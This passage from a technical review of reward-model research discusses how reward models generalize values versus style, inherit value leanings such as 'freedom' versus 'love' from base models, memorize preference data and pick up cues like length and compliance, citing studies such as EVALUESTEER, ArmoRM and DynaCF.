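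People and language models can draw different conclusions from the same ambiguous examples. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared them on the number game, in which a player infers a concept from example numbers. People moved flexibly between mathematical rules and similarity, and could generalize from one example. The models relied more on rules and needed more examples.

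A test of whether models generalize values should compare them with people, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did with an algorithm. In that study, people and the algorithm inferred someone's preferences from the same data, and both made the same kinds of inferences, such as explaining some choices by false beliefs or strong temptations. If people who read the law-firm examples also expected the user to choose frequent updates, the models' low scores would look much less worrying.

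### From prompts to trained reward models

The benchmark tests models that learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. A trained reward model may generalize differently, although reward models also have style shortcuts. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest testing whether fine-tuning can teach a model to follow the value.

The perfect link between value and style is also artificial. Real preference data usually contain some comparisons that separate the two, so a reward model that relied only on style would make mistakes in training. The researchers call their design a worst case, which they chose because it forces the model to follow one feature or the other.

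When style is partly linked to quality, a developer might try to remove the effect of style statistically. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that this changes what the model predicts. After an adjustment for length, for instance, the model predicts which answer people would choose given the answers' lengths. The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. If more complete answers are usually longer, adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for completeness.

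### When the reward model knows the user's values

A model might follow style because it has failed to infer the user's values. *EVALUESTEER* avoids this problem by describing the user in the prompt. Its 288 simulated users combine 18 sets of values, taken from people who answered the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o wrote pairs of opposing answers to questions such as whether family is important, then rewrote them in the different styles. Four language models and two reward models were asked to choose the answer that suited the user.

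A full profile contains about 200 statements about values and four about style. With the full profile in the prompt, the best models picked the right answer less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy rose above 99%. The second figure is high partly because the benchmark includes only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just the relevant statements. Still, the gap suggests that models have trouble finding the relevant statements in a long description of a person.

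In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other did the reverse. When the prompt did not say which to prioritize, all six models chose the answer with the preferred style more often. The average gap was 33 percentage points, and the largest was 47 points, for a trained reward model called Skywork-Qwen-3-8B. The gap remained when the researchers gave the models four statements of each kind, which suggests that it did not arise just because the original four style statements stood out more than the 200 about values.

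This is stronger evidence of a preference for style than the Deep Value Benchmark provides, because the models were given the values and did not have to infer them. The preference is still not clearly an error, since a profile that lists someone's beliefs and favorite style does not show which they would give up. Many people would presumably choose a long-winded answer that respects their religion over a concise one that does not, but the benchmark has no data on which they would choose.

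When the prompt included the user's values, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 5–6% for GPT-4.1 mini and by 2–4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but it did not help the other two judges. In the Deep Value Benchmark, by contrast, reasoning made models less likely to follow the value. Reasoning may be more useful when the prompt specifies which value to look for.

### Learning preferences in words

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, try to give preference models a better inductive bias. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume that the student likes small classes or a focus on the liberal arts, not names that come early in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats every difference it can detect as a plausible reason. But a language model that explains the choice will usually give sensible reasons, so Wojtowicz and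 colleagues use these explanations to limit what the preference model can learn.

Their method has four main steps:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of options from one area, such as movies, and gives five reasons for choosing each side.
2. It condenses these reasons into a small number of dimensions and describes each in words. The ten dimensions for movies include emotional depth and action intensity, and the ten for moral dilemmas include moral integrity and privacy.
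3. It compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use the Bradley–Terry model to turn these comparisons into scores.
4. A separate network represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers find the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

The preference model then has to learn only ten weights for each person. It calculates the difference in reward between two options as

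r(A) − r(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀d₁₀

where d₁ is how much more of the first dimension A has than B, and w₁ is how much the person cares about it. Suppose A protects privacy more than B by 1 unit and has 0.5 units less moral integrity, and the two are otherwise equal. For someone whose weights are 2 for privacy and 1 for moral integrity, the difference in reward is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The model predicts that this person will choose A 82% of the time.

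Because the dimensions have names, participants can also read the model's conclusions in ordinary language. After a choice, a participant might read "You prioritize moral integrity" and either confirm or remove the statement. In another version, participants choose from five levels, which for movies run from "prefer to skip" to "love". The training penalty then pulls the weights towards these corrections.

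Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on movies with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each choice from that person's other 19. One group only made choices, and the researchers used their data to compare the ten named dimensions with ten random ones. The other two groups also corrected the model, and the researchers used their data to measure what the corrections added to the named dimensions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

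| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding statements that people confirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding ratings on five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the change of −0.7. The gains from corrections depended on how much weight the model gave the corrections. The figures in the table come from settings that the researchers tuned on other participants after the experiment. With the settings used during the experiment, only one of the four gains from corrections was significant, at 1.8 points. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

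Random dimensions are also a fairly weak comparison, so the researchers tried principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the options vary most but doesn't name them. The named dimensions predicted better than these directions on moral dilemmas. On movies, the named dimensions made the model easier to understand but predicted only about as well.

### Better predictions and better values

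The gain in accuracy does not show that the model has learned people's values, because the test choices came from the same pool as the training choices and would share any confound. The experiments did not include a test like the one for the law-firm user, in which a value and a style first appear together and then separately.

Participants in the movie experiment also chose which movie they would rather watch "right now". In Frankfurt's terms, this choice expresses a first-order desire, so a model could predict it better without better representing what people wish they enjoyed. Choosing which action in a dilemma was "more ethical or understandable" comes closer to expressing values.

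A dimension that can be described in words may still reflect style rather than a value. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to chatbot responses, the dimensions included conciseness, structure and formality, which would probably count as shallow in the Deep Value Benchmark. The 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, and the researchers did not test them with people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that agreement between people's choices and a language model's does not by itself show that they choose in the same way.

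The corrections could still help with values because they contain information that the choices don't. If a model showed both possible conclusions about the law-firm user, the user could remove the wrong one.

That depends on people knowing and reporting what they care about. In the movie experiment, people who confirmed or removed statements clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, even though it predicted their choices no better. They may have recognized something true about themselves that 20 choices were too few to reveal, or they may just have liked the description.

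## Value leanings that come from the base model

When the preference data fit both a value and a style, they can't determine which one a reward model follows, but pretraining might. A reward model is built from a base model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it may favor some values over others before it is trained on any comparisons.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

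In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) look for such leanings using exhaustive token search. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model treats as one unit. The researchers give a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sort the results. A model built on Meta's Llama 3 scores about 128,000 answers, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 scores about 256,000. Scoring every token guarantees that the search finds the model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

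Two of the ten open reward models tested, all of which had high scores on RewardBench, came from the same developer but had different base models. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "imagination" and "opportunity" close behind. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

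Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected responses of the preference data. If so, the models learned to penalize any mention of a group instead of only abuse directed at it.

Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question made little difference to the scores, but asking for the worst thing did not simply reverse the order. Code fragments scored badly as answers to both questions, and noncommittal ones such as "depends" scored well on both. When the question asked for the best thing, scores in nine of the ten models differed more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. When the question asked for the worst, half of the models showed the opposite pattern. Developers normally ask raters which response is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues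 worry that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive each word was, this still held in five models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the "worst" question. A word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer, but it strongly affects what a language model learns in pretraining, so this tendency may come from the base model.

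### Comparing the scores with people's rankings

The researchers compared the scores with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, such as bike lanes and sliced bread, and choose which they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 people. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

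On average, tau was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model therefore ordered about 65% of pairs the same way people did, and about 78% the same way another reward model did.

Out of more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked "the universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th.

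Low agreement is only weak evidence that the models have the wrong values. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, they see pictures, and they may rank something higher without thinking it is greater. These differences could explain why the models rank the universe lower, but they seem unlikely to explain the ranking of "Black people", especially because the token search revealed a similar problem.

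### Agency and communion

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. It used two categories from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers forming and maintaining relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The word lists came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated.

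The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. In the "best" versions, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. Both differences reversed in the "worst" versions, which rules out that each family simply gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

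The differences had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart and the two families' ranks overlapped a great deal. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other family about 61% of the time.

The contrast is clearer among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a developer optimizes a policy. On average, the top ten tokens included five words of communion and none of agency for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 of communion and 2.3 of agency for the Llama-based models. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, since their top tokens still included more words of communion than of agency.

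The researchers also tested words for five moral concerns. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to rank those words highly and are weaker evidence about values.

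### The same leaning before preference training

If the leanings come from the base models, they should be visible before any preference training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to the same kinds of words. Llama ranked words of agency higher and Gemma ranked words of communion higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

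They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward model. Inverting the formula for an optimized policy gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's, plus a constant. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model is calculated the same way.

The raw ratio has a practical problem, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

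score = ½(p + q) × log(q / p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama does so 20% of the time, the score is 0.4 × (−1.1), or about −0.44. If the probabilities are one in a trillion and one in a billion, the logarithm is much larger, at 6.9, but the weight makes the score practically zero.

Of the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap usually grew with model size.

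Reward models can also disagree when their base models differ only in the random seed used for pretraining. But a leaning that recurs across the sizes and minor versions of a model family is harder to attribute to chance. It presumably comes from differences in the companies' training text or methods, but the experiments do not show which.

### Training on identical comparisons

The public reward models differed in other ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from instruction-trained versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) and used the same comparisons and settings for both. They repeated the token search every 1,000 training steps.

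On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

The researchers then trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and they estimate that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow at all on the first dataset, and on the second it remained even with the most data.

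A pair of Llama-based and Gemma-based models from another group still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. The researchers' own models were small and were trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a limited correction to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the leaning.

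A leaning can survive a lot of training if few comparisons bear on it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked language models' stances on contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, over the course of training. Training on two common preference datasets changed these stances very little, and the chosen and rejected responses in those datasets usually took similar stances. The researchers then generated pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs changed the models' stances considerably. PPO still had almost no effect, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for drifting from the reference model.

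In these experiments, most of the stances took shape during supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. On immigration, the same Llama model became more neutral after fine-tuning on one set of examples and more supportive after fine-tuning on another. Developers often build reward models on language models that have already been fine-tuned this way, so reward models can inherit leanings from fine-tuning as well as from pretraining.

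### From single words to full responses

A one-word answer is an unusual input for a reward model trained on comparisons of whole responses. In Christian and colleagues' 2025 search, the Llama-based model gave "freedom" a score of 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that 53% of people would prefer "freedom" to "LOVE" and 72% would prefer "LOVE" to "love". Putting "love" in capitals raised the score almost as much as replacing it with "freedom".

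The researchers also searched for high-scoring multi-token answers in one Gemma-based model. They could not try every combination, so they repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score. Some results resembled the one-word answers, such as "LIFE" and "LOVE" with added punctuation or formatting marks, but many were ungrammatical or full of emojis. Neither of the two token-search papers trained a language model on the scores to test whether its full responses would show the same leaning.

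Another study gives some reason to doubt that the leanings carry over directly. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, with options that included indirect replies such as "not amazing". From the models' choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model with every combination of two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, and the differences between base models persisted through training.

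This supports the finding that leanings come from the base model. Qwen generally gave less weight to kindness than Llama did, which is surprising because the Qwen-based reward model had favored words of communion more. The two studies used different sizes of model and measured different things, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that a high score for the word "love" does not mean a reward model will favor kind responses.

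Scores for single words are better evidence of whether reward models differ than of what they would reward in practice. If two models trained on identical comparisons rank "freedom" and "love" differently, the comparisons did not determine that ranking.

### Training on one value at a time

A base model could also affect how learning one value changes others. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) note in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that values are interrelated, so training a model on one can change its behavior on another. In earlier work, for example, training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to flatter users.

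Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this spillover on a large scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using language models rather than reward models. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when the person hopes for praise, and avoiding unnecessary padding. For each of 49 values, they trained a model with DPO on 4,000 comparisons in which one response clearly followed that value better. They also trained a model on each of the 66 values by supervised fine-tuning, with 5,000 example responses. They did all this for four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families.

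The test had 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. Another language model judged how well each action followed a given value. If training raises a model's score on a value, the spillover is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. Suppose a model scores 0.60 on kindness, and training on honesty raises that score to 0.70. The gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so the spillover is 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45, the loss is 0.15 out of the original 0.60, so the spillover is −0.25.

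When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on one value with DPO, the spillover to other values was substantial. The average effect was 0.33 on the value being trained and 0.18, ignoring direction, on each of the others.

They then tried to predict the spillover before training. Predictions based on how similar the values' written descriptions were had a correlation of just 0.05 with the real spillover. The best methods used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One of these methods compares persona vectors. A value's persona vector is the average difference in activations between responses that follow the value and responses that oppose it, and two values count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions. The best activation-based predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the spillover.

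No prediction based on similarity could reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may change kindness more than training on kindness changes honesty. Liu and colleagues calculated that this limits the correlation to about 0.89. The best methods explain about 20% of the variation in rank (the square of the correlation), compared with 79% at the limit. Internal activations therefore contain information about spillover, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

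Training data can help predict how a model's values will change. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted these changes from a model's activations on the actual DPO comparisons, with a correlation of 0.74. That is an easier problem in one respect, because the method can use the data that will cause the change.

Liu and colleagues also found that persona vectors can help predict whether a model will return to its trained values after a violation. They trained models on 64 sets of six values and then inserted a reply that violated the set into each conversation, as if the model had written it. Models trained on sets of similar values were more likely to return to those values in their next reply. The correlation was 0.43 when they measured similarity with persona vectors, but only 0.12 and not statistically significant when they used written descriptions.

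### Different leanings, similar connections

Patterns of similarity between values were much the same across the eight combinations of base model and training method, with an average correlation of 0.84. Patterns of spillover had an average correlation of 0.76. Liu and colleagues treat these results as initial evidence that language models share a way of organizing values.

Some of the agreement in spillover may come from the training data instead. Spillover patterns had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 across base models trained with the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 across training methods, even within a single base model. Each method had its own data, which were the same for every base model. If the comparisons meant to teach honesty also favored short responses, every model trained on them would learn some brevity too. The persona vectors are less open to this objection because they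 came from responses that the models wrote themselves. But four models from two families are a small sample, and developers often pretrain on much of the same public text.

The two findings are compatible. Two voters can agree that lower taxes usually mean fewer public services and still want different amounts of each. Similarly, Llama and Gemma could connect values in similar ways but prioritize them differently. In both cases, something besides the preference data affects what a model values. The evidence about connections comes from language models, so it is less direct for reward models. But a language model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, so a similar effect in explicit reward models seems likely.

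A developer can find priorities that differ between base models by training a reward model on each and comparing their scores, but associations that all the base models share are harder to notice this way. If they all associate warmth with flattery, a dataset that favors warm responses could teach every reward model to favor flattering ones, and their scores would still agree.

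## What reward models learn from preference datasets

A preference dataset records people's choices, but it also reflects how they were collected, including which models wrote the responses and where the raters came from. A reward model can use any of this to predict choices. It can also memorize individual comparisons, which helps it predict only those comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines which comparisons reward models memorize and which features they rely on for new comparisons.

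### Measuring memorization

Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the average probability that reward models trained on a given comparison give to the person's choice, minus the average probability from reward models trained without that comparison.

Suppose the first group of models gives the person's choice a probability of 0.90 and the second group gives it 0.35. The counterfactual memorization is 0.55, so the models had to learn this case individually. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.85, it would be only 0.10, because the models could mostly predict the choice from other comparisons. A comparison that every model gets wrong also has a low score, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyze the two probabilities separately.

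They used two datasets in which people talked to chatbots and chose between replies:

- PRISM has about 57,900 comparisons from 1,396 people in 38 countries. Each conversation opened with replies from up to four of 21 language models, which the person rated from 1 to 100. The model with the best rating then wrote all the later replies.
- The part of Community Alignment that they used has about 137,000 comparisons from roughly 770 English-speaking people in India and the United States. A single Llama model wrote four varied replies at each turn, and the person picked a favorite.

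For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model with one billion parameters on each of 25 subsets. They included each person's comparisons in 20 subsets and left them all out of the other five, so that no model could learn a person's tastes from some choices and then be tested on the rest. Accuracy on new comparisons peaked after one pass through the data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment. They trained for three passes to study memorization, and accuracy fell to 63% and 69%. In a few longer runs, the models seemed to memorize all their training data.

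The researchers then used automated tools to label every response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added information from the datasets about the users and the models that wrote the responses. They trained a small network to predict from this data how well the reward models would do on each comparison, and calculated how much each group of features contributed to the predictions. The table shows the average size of these contributions for comparisons in the reward models' training data ("seen") and for those outside it ("new").

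| Group of features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, new | Community, seen | Community, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly users preferred the response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | Same model | Same model |
| Who the user was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

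Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model and ten subsets. The larger model memorized slightly more, but the same groups of features mattered most. These results may not hold for the even larger reward models that developers often use.

### Memorizing the easy choices

Verhoeven and colleagues found that the more strongly a user preferred the chosen response, the better reward models did on that comparison if they had trained on it. On new comparisons, the strength of the preference made much less difference. One might have expected the opposite, with the models learning general rules for obvious cases and memorizing the difficult ones.

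The researchers attribute this to the training penalty. A model can safely reduce its average penalty by widening the gap between two scores that are already in the right order, which is easiest when the choice is clear. But this does little to help the model with new comparisons.

Some of this pattern may come from the method. For PRISM, the researchers used a training penalty that depends on how strongly the user preferred the response, which could link strong preferences to better performance in training. They did not have these ratings for Community Alignment, so they estimated preference strength from cases where several users judged the same responses. If those users disagree, no reward model can give a high probability to all their choices, however much it memorizes.

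### Recognizing the writer

In the PRISM dataset, the most important feature was which language model had written each response. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but they could detect differences in style. They ranked about nine in ten pairs of language models in the same order as users did. When a user picked a response from a generally unpopular language model, reward models that had trained on that comparison did only moderately worse than usual, while the others did much worse. This suggests that the reward models learned which language models people usually prefer and memorized the exceptions.

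A cue that merely accompanies better answers can improve a reward model's test accuracy. Suppose a dataset compares a careful chatbot with a careless one, and people prefer the careful one's answers 80% of the time. The careful chatbot also opens every answer with a summary, which the careless one never does. The same two chatbots wrote the held-out answers, so a reward model can be right on 80% of those comparisons by always preferring the answer with the summary, without assessing whether either answer is correct.

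If both answers come from a third chatbot that never writes summaries, the cue is useless. If the careless chatbot starts opening with summaries and the careful one stops, the reward model will be right only 20% of the time. A policy trained on its scores could also learn to write summaries without becoming more careful. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did worse when the same chatbot had written both responses, though such responses are probably also more alike and harder to choose between.

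Larger reward models have similar problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases towards the styles of particular language models, as well as problems with length, flattery and overconfidence.

In Community Alignment, one model wrote every response, but the reward models still learned something about the users. They did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. The clearest difference was that almost all of the less educated group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which was meant to include more people like them.

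Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artifact of how the dataset was built. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data cannot show which one matters. If people with less education want different things from a chatbot, a reward model should learn those differences. The poor results on new comparisons would then mean that the model had learned too little about what these people want.

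Verhoeven and colleagues suggest checking whether a reward model depends on such cues by testing it on writers or groups of users absent from its training data. An ordinary random split puts the same writers in both the training and test sets, so a model can score higher by recognizing them.

### Preferring long and compliant answers

Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for new PRISM comparisons as for those in the training data. The reward models tended to predict that the longer or more complex response would win. When the shorter one had won, they usually had to memorize the result. In the most heavily memorized comparisons, the chosen response was often very brief, sometimes a single word.

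Reward models showed a similar bias toward compliance. They did best when the chosen response complied with the request and the rejected one did not, and much worse when the user had preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization, because the models apply a rule that usually works on the training data to other cases by default. A policy can then earn a high score with long, compliant responses even when a short answer or a refusal would be better.

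Flattery, by contrast, had little effect overall. The reward models did worse on new comparisons when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, so they do not seem to have learned a general preference for responses that do this.

Verhoeven and colleagues note that these results, which are associations, do not show how the reward models compute their scores. Each comparison was missing from only five training subsets, so the estimates for new comparisons are noisy.

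### Finding features without a list

An analysis based on 84 chosen features cannot find a feature that nobody thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find features. This network learns a list of features and describes each input with only a few of them. For each pair of responses, the input was the difference between their numerical representations. The autoencoder learned 32 features for each dataset and used about four per pair. A language model then examined pairs with high values of a feature and described it in words, and a second language model checked the description on other pairs.

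The researchers estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same. Some results from five of their seven datasets are below. LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots, and HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
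|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
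| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

A reward model trained on LMArena would learn to penalize refusals, while one trained on HH-RLHF would learn to reward refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that this may teach a reward model contradictory preferences.

The features capture much of what a reward model can learn, but not all of it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Some users in Community Alignment explained their choices, and about 60% of their explanations matched at least one feature found in the pair of responses they were comparing. The match rate was 33% for randomly chosen features absent from the pair.

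This method also helps explain why compliance mattered more in PRISM than in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM responses often differ in whether they engage with a question, while Community Alignment responses differ more in topic and values. A reward model cannot learn how people feel about refusals from a dataset in which both responses in every pair comply.

The exact list of features is less certain. Verhoeven and colleagues struggled to reproduce it with their own autoencoders, which often learned several features that meant nearly the same thing. They got more distinct features by also training the autoencoders to predict how much the reward models had memorized each comparison.

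Movva and colleagues analyze the data, which shows what a reward model could learn from it. Another approach is to search a finished reward model for biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) used language models to do this and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often favors responses with made-up content or with redundant spaces, a feature few developers would have thought to test.

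### What a labeled score can show

A developer might try to make a reward model easier to interpret by giving it a separate score for each quality. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. A second, smaller network takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each score. The final reward is the weighted sum.

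If ArmoRM gives an answer a high honesty score, the conclusion that the model values honesty combines three separate claims.

The weakest claim is that the network contains information about honesty. Each of ArmoRM's scores is a linear probe of the network's activations. Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and fitted the probes to existing ratings. If the honesty score predicts new honesty ratings well, the network must contain information related to them. Training another linear probe to predict the honesty score would add little, because that score is already a linear function of the same activations.

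A stronger claim is that the final reward depends on this information. In ArmoRM, whether it does depends on the prompt, which determines the weight of each score. If the honesty score has a weight of 0.3, raising it by 0.2 raises the final reward by 0.06, as long as nothing else changes. If its weight is 0, the honesty score has no effect on the reward, however accurate it is.

Most reward models have only one score, so it is harder to tell what the score depends on. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two ways to find out, using ArmoRM and a Skywork model. The first measures how much each component of the network adds directly to the final score. The second replaces a component's activations with those from the other response in the pair and measures how much the score changes. The average rank correlation between the two methods was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM,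 so the components that seemed to contribute most were generally not the ones whose replacement changed the score most.

This can happen because a component may add little to the score directly but supply information that later components need. Other components may also compensate when one changes. Nadaf tested parts of the network, not qualities such as honesty, but finding such a quality in a network likewise does not show that changing it would change the reward.

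The remaining claim, that the score agrees with people, also needs its own test. ArmoRM's honesty score was trained on GPT-4's ratings, so it could match those ratings and still differ from what people consider honest. A score that matched people's views of honesty could still predict their choices poorly if they chose mainly for clarity. It could also predict their choices well only because honest answers tend to have other qualities that people like.

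The last possibility is a concern for ArmoRM because Wang and colleagues found that most of its scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. They subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each of the others to remove this correlation on one dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, and an ordinary reward model with the same kind of base model scored 83.6. This is good evidence for the combined score, but it does not show that each of the 19 labels is accurate.

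### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

If a reward model's preference for a response depends on its formatting, training on that comparison may lead the model to reward the wrong thing. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), short for dynamic counterfactual sensitivity, reduces the influence of such comparisons during training. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen response that keep the content but have plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. During training, the method measures how much these changes affect the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores.

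Each comparison starts with a weight of 1. The method subtracts the average change in the gap between the two responses' scores, and subtracts more if the altered response scores below the rejected one. The weight never falls below 0.1. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. If removing the bold text lowers the chosen response's score to 1.7, the gap has changed by 0.3 and the comparison gets a weight of 0.7. If the score falls to 0.8, the chosen response scores below the rejected one and the weight drops to 0.1.

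Liu and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models, mainly using RM-Bench, whose hard items give the worse answer the more appealing style.

| Model and training | RM-Bench, hard items | RM-Bench, overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary | 41.3% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 50.0% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 49.8% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
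| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 54.4% | 74.2% | 68.0% |

The method has to keep updating the weights, because a comparison that is misleading at one stage of training may be harmless at another. When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model got 38.5% of the hard items right, worse than with no weights.

These are real gains, but 50% on the hard items is no better than guessing, and the larger model improved less. The method changes only the chosen responses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may sometimes remove useful content or leave the misleading cue in place. It also requires knowing which cues to look for. If the rules remove only bold text, a reward model could still identify a chatbot by its word choice. And if almost every comparison in a dataset shares a confound, giving them all less weight does not provide the missing evidence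 about what people want.

### When people want a longer answer
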